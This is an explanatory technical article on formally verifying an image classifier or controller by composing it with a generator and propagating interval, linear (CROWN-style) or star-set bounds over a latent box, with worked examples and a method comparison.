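# Bounding a generator and a classifier as one network

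## What is being certified when a classifier is checked over a latent box?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, whereas testing can only try samples. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Since about 2020, a few research groups have worked on changes that occur in real camera images, such as thickening fog, shifting light or a tilted object. They train a second network to produce the changed images, join it to the classifier, and verify the two as one network.

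A classifier is a function f that takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits takes 784 pixel values (28 rows of 28) and returns ten scores. Layers of neurons compute the scores from the pixels. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies an activation function to it, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A verifier is a program that takes a network with all its weights, a set of inputs, and a property the outputs should have, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set.

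### The pixel-distance specification

The ordinary specification starts from one image x̄ that the classifier gets right, with label ȳ, and demands that every image close to it keep the label:

if ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x the label ȳ.

The double bars stand for a distance between images and ε for a small radius. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel, so the images within ε form a box in which each pixel may move up or down by up to ε independently of the rest. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), draws both regions for an image of two pixels, where the ℓ∞ region is a square and the ℓ2 region a circle. In practice ε is tiny. It lay between 0.012 and 0.015 in a standard set of digit benchmarks of this kind that Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) ran in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution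 Shifts*.

A sheared digit lies far outside any such box. Shear slants the strokes, so some pixels turn from ink to background and others the reverse, changing by nearly the full range on a scale from 0 to 1. Enlarging ε until the box contains the sheared digit would make the specification impossible to satisfy. Already at ε = 0.5, the box around every image contains the same uniform mid-grey picture, which no classifier can label both 3 and 7. Pixel boxes also describe fog poorly, for a related reason. Fog lightens the whole image and flattens its contrast, changing neighbouring pixels together, but a pixel box also admits every uncoordinated combination of the same changes, most of which look like static.

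Shear has a formula, with one number for its strength, and some verifiers handle such geometric changes directly. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, argue that changes such as snow and natural lighting are often nearly impossible to write as equations, but that one can still collect pairs of clean and altered images. They train a network on these pairs to learn the set of altered images.

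### Describing the changed images with a generator

A generator, or decoder, turns a short vector of numbers into an image. The short vector is the latent vector, z. In the generators of Wu and colleagues it has eight coordinates, while the image has 784 values for MNIST and 3,072 for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Moving z a little changes the image a little, and after suitable training the movement corresponds to something like more fog or less. Give each coordinate of z an interval and the result is a latent box B, for instance all z whose coordinates lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The plain form of the new input set is

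{G(z) : z in B},

that is, every image that the generator G produces from the box.

To ask about fog on one particular photograph, the generator must take the photograph as an input too. Wu and colleagues follow Wong and Kolter in using a conditional VAE, a kind of generator that learns here from the clean and altered pairs, and define

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here x is the clean image. A small auxiliary network takes x as input and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each latent coordinate. The vector z = 0 therefore decodes to an altered image from the centre of the range the model has learned for x, and δ sets how far the set extends from that centre.

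A generator can also take a physical state s as input instead of an image, which gives the set {g(s, z) : s in a range of states, z in B}. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained such a generator for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centreline, its heading error and two latent numbers, and its output is the view from a wing camera, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. They drew each latent number uniformly between −1 and 1, so a box from −1 to 1 in each covers the whole latent range and no δ is needed. The network that receives the generated image steers the aircraft, so the property to prove concerns a range of outputs rather than a label.

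The image-conditioned form includes the factor σ(x) because latent coordinates have no unit of their own. The auxiliary network may give a coordinate mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for one photograph, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 for another. With δ = 0.1, the coordinate ranges from 1.95 to 2.05 for the first and from 1.99 to 2.01 for the second, a tenth of a standard deviation either way in both cases. So δ measures how unusual a change the set allows, relative to the spread that the generator has learned for that image. As Wu and colleagues note, the same δ stands for a different range with each image and each generator, so a larger certified δ does not by itself show that one generator-classifier pair is more robust than another.

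It is also easy to misjudge how much variation a given δ covers. Wu and colleagues test values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If z has eight independent standard normal coordinates, all eight fall between −0.5 and 0.5 about once in 2,200 draws. The box may still cover much of the visible variation in fog, since a generator can load nearly all of it onto one coordinate, and a single coordinate falls in that interval in 38 per cent of draws. One has to look at the decoded images to know how much the weather varies within a box. Wong and Kolter base the radius on data. For twelve kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, they report results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their latent encodings.

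Those radii belong to a Euclidean ball, which is a different shape from a latent box. Wu and colleagues don't say which norm they mean in ‖z‖ ≤ δ, but their method requires input conditions made of linear inequalities. A box can be written that way (in eight dimensions it takes sixteen inequalities), but a ball cannot. The ball of radius δ sits inside the box that runs from −δ to δ in every coordinate, so a proof over the box also covers the ball. A proof over the ball would leave most of the box unchecked, because in eight dimensions the ball fills only about 1.6 per cent of the box's volume and the corners lie 2.8δ from the centre. A misclassified image from near a corner is therefore a failure over the box, but there may be no such failure in the ball.

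### One network from latent vector to scores

The claim to prove is that f gives the label ȳ to every image in S(x). Since S(x) is defined as the set of the generator's outputs as z ranges over the box, this claim is exactly equivalent to saying that f(G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x))) has its highest score at ȳ for every z in the box. The problem now involves a single network, the generator followed by the classifier, and a box of inputs. Verifiers for the pixel-distance specification already accept this kind of problem.

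Once the photograph x is chosen, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants. The verifier therefore doesn't need to analyze the auxiliary network that produced them, only a multiplication and an addition, which form one more linear layer at the front. The MNIST generator takes 792 numbers as input (784 pixels and eight latent coordinates), and only the latent coordinates can vary. In the aircraft problem of Katz and colleagues, four numbers replace 128 pixels. This matters a great deal there because their method divides the input space into cells whose number grows exponentially with its dimension.

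The composed network is deeper than the classifier, though, and a verifier must handle every activation function in it, including the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) that many generators apply to each pixel at the end. One could avoid joining the networks by bounding each pixel of the generated images and then verifying the classifier on the resulting pixel box. This is valid, but the box again includes images with uncoordinated static, which made the pixel box a poor description of fog.

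The proof covers only images that the generator can produce from the box. If real fog has a look that the generator never learned, the proof gives no guarantee for it. The classifier also has to be right on any images the generator produces that no camera would record. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how far each training image lies from the nearest generated one, and Wong and Kolter require a learned set to contain a close approximation of each real altered image.

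Verifiers work with the claim in the form of margins. The margin of the correct class over another class y′ is the difference between their scores, and the quantity of interest is its smallest value over the box:

M(ȳ, y′) = the minimum, over z in B, of f(G(z))_ȳ − f(G(z))_y′.

For the conditional forms, G(z) denotes the generator with its image or state filled in. If M(ȳ, y′) is positive for every other class y′, then ȳ has the top score everywhere in the box. With ten classes, there are nine margins to check. Li and colleagues state the pixel-distance problem the same way, but with a ball of images instead of a box of latent vectors.

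Finding the exact minimum is hard, so most methods compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. Suppose the true smallest margin of a 3 over an 8 is 0.8. A lower bound of 0.3 proves that the classifier scores 3 above 8 everywhere in the box. A lower bound of −0.4 is also valid, but it does not prove this. The gap between the bound and the true minimum, 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, is called the looseness of the bound.

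### Proved, refuted, unknown

"Proved" means that the verifier has established a positive lower bound on every margin over the whole box, either in one calculation or by splitting the box into pieces and bounding each. "Refuted" means that it has found a latent vector in the box whose decoded image the classifier gets wrong. "Unknown" covers the rest, typically cases where time ran out or where the bound was negative and the method had no further steps to run.

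Papers differ on what "violated" means. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a solver can answer holds, violated or unknown, but one that overestimates the reachable outputs may answer violated for a property that holds. The field's annual competition is stricter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe specifications that define a counterexample as an input in the box for which some other class scores highest. A tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists and refutes it by supplying one, which the organisers then run through the network themselves. A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

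The 2026 rules also require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the stated input set. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the input set, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. If a counterexample's output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool now still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a tool that claimed a proof.

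A counterexample from a latent box is more useful in practice than one from a pixel box, because the latent vector decodes to an image that a person can judge. Wu and colleagues point out that if the image shows a recognisable object in fog, the classifier is wrong, and if the image is implausible, the generator needs more training in that region of the latent space.

A verifier is sound if it never claims a proof of something false, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so its running time can grow explosively with the size of the network, and under a time limit even a complete verifier often returns "unknown". *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the risk that bugs make an implementation unsound even where the mathematics is right, which is hard to detect when only one tool claims a proof and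 no other tool can find a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about an idealised, full-precision network may not hold for the deployed one, because rounding can change its behaviour. The paper exploits this gap to mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. A composed network inherits both problems, though rounding arguably matters less for the generator, which is never deployed and only defines the set.

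### Where the idea came from

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) extended verification algorithms to models with random latent inputs, including VAEs and conditional VAEs, though its experiments were on neural processes, a family of models that learn functions. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, claim the first verification of visible changes through a generator's latent space. They encoded a photograph of a head and its mirror image as two latent vectors, so that points on the line segment between them decode to the head at intermediate angles. They then checked whether a baldness classifier keeps its answer along the whole segment. The segment is a latent box with one coordinate, the fraction of the distance from one vector to the other.

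Wong and Kolter's work, also from 2020, supplied the image-conditioned set S(x) and a theory of when a conditional VAE captures the real changes. They certified by randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. They did not verify the composed network. In 2021, Katz and colleagues explicitly joined generator and controller, building the generator from ReLUs to suit the available tools.

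Wu and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2022. They used Wong and Kolter's sets but proved the property deterministically, and they allowed sigmoid outputs, which the earlier verification work had excluded by assumption. They presented the paper at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in February 2023. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) applied the approach to changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*. LVM stands for latent variable model, the broader family that includes VAEs.

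## How are bounds carried through the generator and the classifier together?

To find a lower bound on the smallest margin, a verifier starts from the latent box and works through the composed network layer by layer. Each layer is either an affine layer, which computes weighted sums of its inputs x plus constants, y = Wx + b, or an activation layer, which applies a function such as the ReLU to each input separately. Convolutions are affine. Bounding methods differ mainly in how much information about each neuron they carry to the next layer.

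### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. It is convenient to write them as a centre c and a radius r, so that the neuron's value lies between c − r and c + r. If the inputs of an affine layer have centres c and radii r, its outputs have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A weight of −2 flips an input's interval and doubles its length, so it adds 2r to the radius, just as a weight of +2 does. For an activation that never decreases, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval.

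The latent box gives the first centres and radii. One sweep through the composed network then gives an interval for the margin, using about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. In *Provably robust deep generative models*, Condessa and Kolter (2020) carried intervals through a VAE's decoder by these rules to get a range for every pixel. They did this to train the VAE so that small changes to an input image could not drastically lower the likelihood the model gives it, rather than to certify a classifier.

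A made-up generator with one latent number and two pixels is enough to show what goes wrong when a classifier comes next. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the pixels be

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.4z and x₂ = 0.5 − 0.4z.

As z rises, the first pixel, x₁, brightens and the second, x₂, darkens by the same amount. Each pixel has centre 0.5 and radius 0.4, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. If we bound the pixels separately, the margin has centre 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 and radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so its interval is −0.4 to 1.2. This interval is too loose to show that the margin is positive. The margin is in fact exactly 0.4 for every z in the box, because the two z terms cancel.

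The value −0.4 comes from an image in which both pixels equal 0.1. The first pixel reaches 0.1 only at z = −1 and the second only at z = 1, so the generator never produces that image. Its images lie on a line segment from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and the pixel box is the whole square around the segment. The box loses the fact that all the pixels depend on the same few latent values. In a full-sized classifier, each neuron in the first layers sums over many pixels, so changes that would cancel in every generated image add up in the radius.

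Joining the two networks does not fix this by itself. Interval bounds on the composed network in the example also end at −0.4, because the margin is computed from two separate intervals. The bounds have to preserve the dependence on z through the pixel layer.

Interval bounds can still be useful if the network was trained with them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that although the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, a suitable loss and training schedule lets a network adapt until they become tight. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, tested a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences in which some words may change to synonyms. Interval bounds certified 0.6 per cent of the test sentences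 after ordinary training and 76.9 per cent after interval-based training. Anyone who wants to verify an existing classifier over an existing generator can't assume that either network was trained this way.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear bound propagation keeps linear functions instead of single numbers, and usually works from the output back towards the input. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. Another method, DeepPoly, works in much the same way. In the two-pixel example, the verifier starts from the margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 and substitutes the formulas for the pixels:

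(0.5 + 0.4z) + (0.5 − 0.4z) − 0.6 = 0.4 + 0·z.

The coefficient of z is zero before the box enters the calculation, so the bound is exactly 0.4. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear bounds add no error on compositions of linear functions. The bound is therefore exact for any chain of affine layers, and all the looseness comes from the activations.

Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes y through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Both cases are linear and cost nothing. The neuron is unstable when l < 0 < u, because the graph then has a corner inside the interval and no single line fits it. The verifier replaces the graph by the region between two lines:

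a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any fixed a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest line that stays above the graph. The lower line goes through the origin, and its slope a can be chosen freely. With l = −5 and u = 7, the upper line is (7/12)(y + 5). It is furthest from the ReLU at y = 0, where the line equals 2.92 and the ReLU equals 0.

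Now suppose the verifier has already shown that the margin is at least ΣAⱼxⱼ + c, where each xⱼ is the output of a ReLU with input yⱼ. It wants a valid lower bound in terms of the yⱼ. If Aⱼ is positive, a smaller xⱼ makes the sum smaller, so the verifier puts in the lower line. If Aⱼ is negative, it puts in the upper line. The new coefficient of yⱼ is therefore

Aⱼ·aⱼ if Aⱼ ≥ 0, and Aⱼ·uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) if Aⱼ < 0,

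and each upper line also adds the constant −Aⱼuⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ), which is negative here and so lowers the bound. Passing back through the affine layer y = Wx + b needs no approximation: the coefficients become AW, and the constant grows by Ab. Repeating the two steps takes the bound through the classifier, across the pixels, and through the generator, until only the latent vector is left:

margin ≥ A₀·z + c, for every z in B.

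The last step is to evaluate this over the box. If B has centre z₀ and radius rⱼ in coordinate j, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

A₀·z₀ − Σ|A₀,ⱼ|rⱼ + c.

The linear bound reaches its minimum when each latent coordinate is at the end of its interval that gives the lower value. Computing this minimum takes absolute values, as the interval rule does, but only once, on a few latent coordinates, after any terms that can cancel have cancelled. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses the minimum of such a bound as its certificate. A negative minimum leaves the answer "unknown" because interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes.

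A slightly larger network shows the procedure with ReLUs in it. The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper has a network with two inputs, z₁ between −2 and 2 and z₂ between −1 and 3, and these layers:

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = −3z₁ + 4z₂

v₁ = 4·ReLU(y₁) − 2·ReLU(y₂) and v₂ = 2·ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

m = −2·ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂).

Intervals put m between −56 and 32. The true minimum is −33, at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1.5. For the linear bound, take every lower slope a to be 0. The first layer gives y₁ between −5 and 7 and y₂ between −10 and 18, so both neurons are unstable. Substituting back from v₁ and from v₂ puts v₁ between −36 and 28, and v₂ between 0 and 24.3. The second ReLU of that layer is therefore stable and passes v₂ through. For the first, the upper line is (28/64)(v₁ + 36), and

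m ≥ −0.875(v₁ + 36) + v₂ = −1.5·ReLU(y₁) + 2.75·ReLU(y₂) − 31.5.

ReLU(y₁) has coefficient −3.5 through v₁ and +2 through v₂. These combine to −1.5 before the bound is carried further back, whereas interval bounds would treat the two contributions separately. Replacing ReLU(y₁) with its linear upper bound and ReLU(y₂) with 0 gives −1.75z₁ − 0.875z₂ − 35.875, whose minimum over the box is −42. This reduces the looseness from 23 to 9.

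The classifier's last layer allows the same kind of improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is better to subtract the two rows of weights in that layer first, so that the network outputs the margin between the two scores. Bounding the correct class's score from below and the other class's score from above, and then subtracting, can give a looser bound, because the two scores depend on the same neurons and their worst cases may occur at different images.

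### Bounds for every activation, and their cost

The two lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier needs limits on the input of every unstable neuron before it can draw them. The sigmoid at a generator's pixel outputs also needs lines that depend on such limits. The limits have to hold over the whole latent box, and looser limits give looser lines. If the limits −5 and 7 in the earlier example were doubled to −10 and 14, the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU would double from 2.92 to 5.83. The wider gap would then loosen the limits of the next layer, which is one reason why bounds loosen with depth.

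*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get these intermediate bounds, which is to treat the intermediate layer as the network's output and propagate bounds from there. The verifier does this for the first layer, then for the second using the lines from the first, and so on up to the margin. This takes a lot of computation because each run starts from every neuron in the layer.

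Evaluating the network once takes an amount of computation r. Xu and colleagues estimate that a backward pass from K outputs takes about K·r, since every neuron it passes through needs K coefficients, one for each output. With nine margins, this is a small amount of computation. Computing the intermediate bounds the same way requires backward passes from N outputs, where N is the number of neurons that need bounds. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total computation at order m²n³, so adding a generator as deep and as wide as the classifier would multiply it by four.

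Generators are also widest at or near the image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verifies camera-based controllers for simulated tasks. Its generator takes only two numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and returns a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels. Each of the 9,216 pixels passes through a sigmoid or a clamp that keeps it between 0 and 1, and the controller's first layer has another 9,216 neurons. The layers listed in the paper have about 40,300 neurons that feed into an activation, all determined by those two numbers. A full matrix of the coefficients that express the controller's first layer in terms of the pixels would have 85 million entries.

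The forward mode that Xu and colleagues describe starts at the input instead and gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear function of z directly. In Geng and colleagues' network, each function has two coefficients and a constant, however large the image. Forward mode takes about d·r computation, where d is the number of varying inputs. It is inefficient for a pixel-distance specification, which lets every pixel vary. It suits a composed network better, because only z varies and z has far fewer entries than the image has pixels. Xu and colleagues remarked in 2020 that forward mode might suit generative models with large outputs, and left it for future work.

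Forward mode is faster than backward substitution but gives somewhat looser bounds. Suppose two neurons both copy the output of a ReLU whose input y lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is the first copy minus the second. The true margin is always 0. Backward substitution finds a net coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0 for the ReLU, so it doesn't need the ReLU's upper and lower lines. Forward mode gives each copy its own pair of lines, then subtracts the upper line of the second copy, (y + 1)/2, from the lower line of the first, say 0, which gives a lower bound of −1. This is a milder form of the two-pixel problem, in which forward mode keeps the dependence on z but does not record that the two neurons share the same activation.

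Geng and colleagues' forward+backward hybrid uses the forward mode for all the intermediate bounds, then runs a single backward pass from the output. This avoids a backward pass for each neuron of the image layer, while the final pass still recovers cancellations in the last substitution. Xu and colleagues' normally trained Transformer classified 82 per cent of unchanged test sentences correctly. Against up to six synonym changes, intervals certified 0.6 per cent, the forward mode 35.0 per cent, and forward+backward 38.7 per cent.

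### Choosing the slopes

The lower line of an unstable ReLU may have any slope a from 0 to 1. The area between the line and the ReLU is al²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2. This is linear in a, so the area is smallest at a = 1 if u is at least |l|, and at a = 0 otherwise. CROWN uses this rule, and on Zhang and colleagues' larger ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified pixel radii 19 to 26 per cent larger than an earlier method that gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

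A smaller area at a single neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound on the margin, which is what matters. In the small network above, the area rule picks slope 1 for both neurons of the first layer and gives a lower bound of −78 on m. This is worse than both the −42 from slopes of 0 and the −56 from intervals. Xu and colleagues note that the linear relaxation is provably tighter than the interval one when every slope is 0, a guarantee that the area rule lacks.

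Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so one can search for the best slopes without losing soundness. α-CROWN does this, building on *Fast and Complete* (2020), which used a fast gradient-based procedure to tighten linear bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the procedure, which first computes one interval for each layer and gives each unstable ReLU a starting slope. It then computes the output bound, differentiates it with respect to all the slopes, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. It repeats this for T rounds, which takes T full backward passes, and keeps the result. DeepPoly is the case T = 0, with each slope fixed at 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb.

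In the small network, the slope that matters in the final pass is the one for ReLU(y₂). With the intermediate bounds held fixed, slope 0 gives a lower bound on m of −42, slope 1 gives −66, and a slope of about 0.08 gives −40.7. Tightening the intermediate bounds helps more. Using a slope of 0.29 for the same neuron in the pass that bounds v₁ lowers the upper bound on v₁ from 28 to 24.5. With that bound and a newly chosen final slope, the lower bound on m rises to −36.75. No choice of slopes reaches −33, which requires a different relaxation or splitting.

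The best slope for a neuron depends on which output the pass is bounding, so the same neuron had a best slope of 0.29 in one pass and 0.07 in the other. To get the full benefit, a verifier must therefore keep a separate set of slopes for every neuron it bounds. This may be acceptable for a classifier with a few thousand neurons. Adding a generator's image layers would require tens of thousands of sets, and the computation that forward+backward avoids would have to be done T times.

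### Star sets, and four methods side by side

Set-based methods track the whole set of reachable values instead of using bounding functions. A star set describes a set of images as a centre image plus a sum of basis images, each multiplied by a variable, with linear inequalities that limit the values of the variables. The two-pixel example is a star set with centre (0.5, 0.5), one basis image (0.4, −0.4) and one variable between −1 and 1. All the pixels share the same variables, so the image layer adds no approximation error, and affine layers are handled exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the approximate version adds a new variable and confines it to the triangle formed by the upper line and the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1, so the method doesn't have to choose a slope. The slow step is computing the limits l and u. Geng and colleagues solve two linear programs for each pixel, a minimisation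 and a maximisation, or 18,432 for one 96 by 96 image.

Their paper has the most direct comparison of these approaches on a network that contains a generator. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging a pendulum, and braking a car before it hits a stopped one. Each task had a generator with three dense and three image-producing layers, and a controller with two convolutional and two dense layers. The generator took two state variables and no latent vector, so each input box was a range of physical states. From each starting box, the verifier bounded the controller's action, used interval arithmetic to compute the next box of states from those bounds, and repeated this for 20 steps. The researchers ran ten starting boxes per task, with widths of 1, 3 or 10 per cent of the full range of starting states. Some boxes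 were comfortably safe, some were near the boundary and some were unsafe. The researchers did no splitting and varied only the method of bounding the composed network.

Each width below is the distance between the lower and upper bounds on a number that measures how well the system meets its requirement. That number is zero or more exactly when the requirement holds. Times are in seconds per box, for all 20 steps.

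| Task | Intervals | Forward+backward | CROWN | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, width | 0.695 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CartPole, time | 0.07 | 0.81 | 53 | 894 |
| MountainCar, width | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.161 |
| MountainCar, time | 0.08 | 1.11 | 71 | 767 |
| Pendulum, width | 1.533 | 0.847 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| Pendulum, time | 0.10 | 1.07 | 74 | 373 |
| Braking, width | 1.960 | 0.624 | 0.231 | 0.205 |
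| Braking, time | 0.13 | 1.85 | 98 | 149 |

In CartPole, the pole's angle must stay at or below 12 degrees, about 0.21 radians. If the widths of the bounds are also in radians, as the starting angles suggest, the interval method gives a width more than three times that limit. Forward+backward makes it 53 times smaller with less than a second of computing. CROWN and star sets reduce it by only another 0.003, and they take 65 and about 1,100 times as long as forward+backward, respectively.

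Results on the other tasks are less one-sided. On the braking task, CROWN's bounds are 2.7 times narrower than those of forward+backward, and star sets are narrower still. Star sets do slightly worse than CROWN on MountainCar and Pendulum, the two tasks whose controllers end in a tanh, though it is unclear whether the tanh is the cause. Geng and colleagues chose forward+backward because they later split the starting sets into thousands of boxes, and 50 to 100 seconds per box would take too long. For a single hard query, CROWN could well be the better choice.

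Averages over so few boxes are rough. On CartPole the standard deviation of the forward+backward width equals its mean, as one would expect when the largest boxes are ten times as wide as the smallest. The widths also include error from the interval arithmetic for the physics. To separate this from the error in the network bounds, Geng and colleagues compared the forward+backward result with simulated trajectories and with a version that replaced the bounds with a finely sampled range of actions. They attribute 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width, on average, to the bounds on the composed network. The share was between 36 and 62 per cent for the smallest boxes and between 83 and 96 per cent for the largest. So on small boxes a good part of the width is error that all four methods share, and the table understates how much their network bounds differ. The table can also exaggerate the differences,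 because a loose action bound at one step widens the box of states that the next step starts from, and a modest difference between two methods can become large over 20 steps.

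## Why do the bounds loosen inside a deep decoder?

A typical decoder starts with a linear layer that turns its short input into a few hundred numbers. A reshape arranges these as a stack of small grids, called channels, and several stages then each double the grids' height and width until they reach image size. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, build each stage from a transposed convolution, batch normalisation and a ReLU. The decoder of Geng and colleagues is similar but has no normalisation. Its dense layers expand two numbers to 32, then 64, then 432, which the reshape turns into three channels of 12 by 12. Three transposed convolutions enlarge the grids to 24 by 24, 48 by 48 and 96 by 96.

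A verifier can carry linear bounds through many of these steps without loosening them. The reshape only renumbers the neurons. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel by amounts fixed in training, so it is an affine map during verification.

### Transposed convolutions

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes one weighted sum at each position. A transposed convolution multiplies the whole kernel by one input value and writes the scaled copy into the output. For each subsequent input value, it writes the next copy a fixed number of positions further along, called the stride, and it adds the copies where they overlap. For an input of length i, a kernel of length k, a stride of s and p positions trimmed from each end, the output has length s(i − 1) + k − 2p. Geng and colleagues use k = 4, s = 2 and p = 1, so a length of 12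 becomes 2·11 + 4 − 2 = 24.

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes a convolution as multiplication by a sparse matrix C. A 3 by 3 kernel on a 4 by 4 grid gives a 2 by 2 output, so C has 4 rows and 16 columns. The transposed convolution with the same kernel multiplies by the transpose of C, which maps 4 numbers to 16. The transposed convolution is therefore an affine layer y = Wx + b, and backward substitution handles it exactly.

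Take the kernel (−1, 0, 1) with stride 2 and two inputs that both equal z, where z lies between −1 and 1. The first copy of the kernel puts −z, 0 and z in positions 1 to 3, and the second puts −z, 0 and z in positions 3 to 5. The output is

(−z, 0, z − z, 0, z) = (−z, 0, 0, 0, z).

The middle value is always 0, and linear bounds in z give exactly 0. Interval bounds use only the fact that each input lies between −1 and 1, so they give −2 to 2. Equal inputs are an extreme case, but neighbouring values in a decoder's first grid tend to move together because all 432 depend on the same two numbers.

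A verifier still needs code for the layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes a decoder whose transposed convolutions would have needed a new rule in the bounding software. The paper replaces each one with an upsampling step, which repeats every value, followed by an ordinary convolution, and proves that such a pair always equals some transposed convolution. Many transposed convolutions can't be written as such a pair, but the one in the example can: repeat each z twice and convolve with (−1, 1), and the output is again (−z, 0, 0, 0, z). Linear bounds don't change, but interval bounds depend on how the function is written as well as on the function itself. Here they get worse, since the second and fourth outputs, which were exactly 0 before, now also run from −2 to 2.

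### How interval widths grow with depth

Interval bounds multiply each radius by the absolute value of a weight, so the weights −1 and 1 that overlap in the middle of the example double the radius. In Geng and colleagues' last transposed convolution, each interior pixel sums four values from each of eight channels, so 32 absolute weights contribute to its radius.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare this growth with the true range. For a network of affine layers and an input box with radius r in every coordinate, they show that

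true radius = |W_L ··· W₂W₁| r, and interval radius = |W_L| ··· |W₂||W₁| r.

The true radius comes from multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, after positive and negative terms have cancelled. The interval radius comes from taking absolute values before multiplying, which prevents that cancellation. The ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, which the paper calls tightness, is 1 when the intervals are exact and close to 0 when they are useless. For two layers of random weights with 500 neurons between them, it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Corollaries in the paper show that the ratio falls exponentially with depth.

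Rotations are an even plainer case, because they don't change the size of anything. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, send a box through a chain of random rotations (which may include reflections) of n coordinates. However long the chain, the true range in each coordinate is about √(2n/π) times the original, but interval bounds widen by that factor at every layer. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after three layers the intervals are about 508 times as wide as the original box, when they should be about 8 times as wide.

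Ordinary training doesn't fix this. Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 against attacks, without interval bounds, at two attack strengths. Its tightness was 0.001 at one strength and 0.007 at the other. Training on interval bounds raised these to 0.80 and 0.98, but accuracy on clean images fell from 81.2 to 63.0 per cent and from 69.3 to 42.2 per cent. They computed these ratios for vanishingly small boxes, in which no ReLU changes state, so the looseness comes entirely from ignoring signs. These networks were classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same in a decoder, and nothing in the usual training of a decoder favours weights whose terms all have the same sign.

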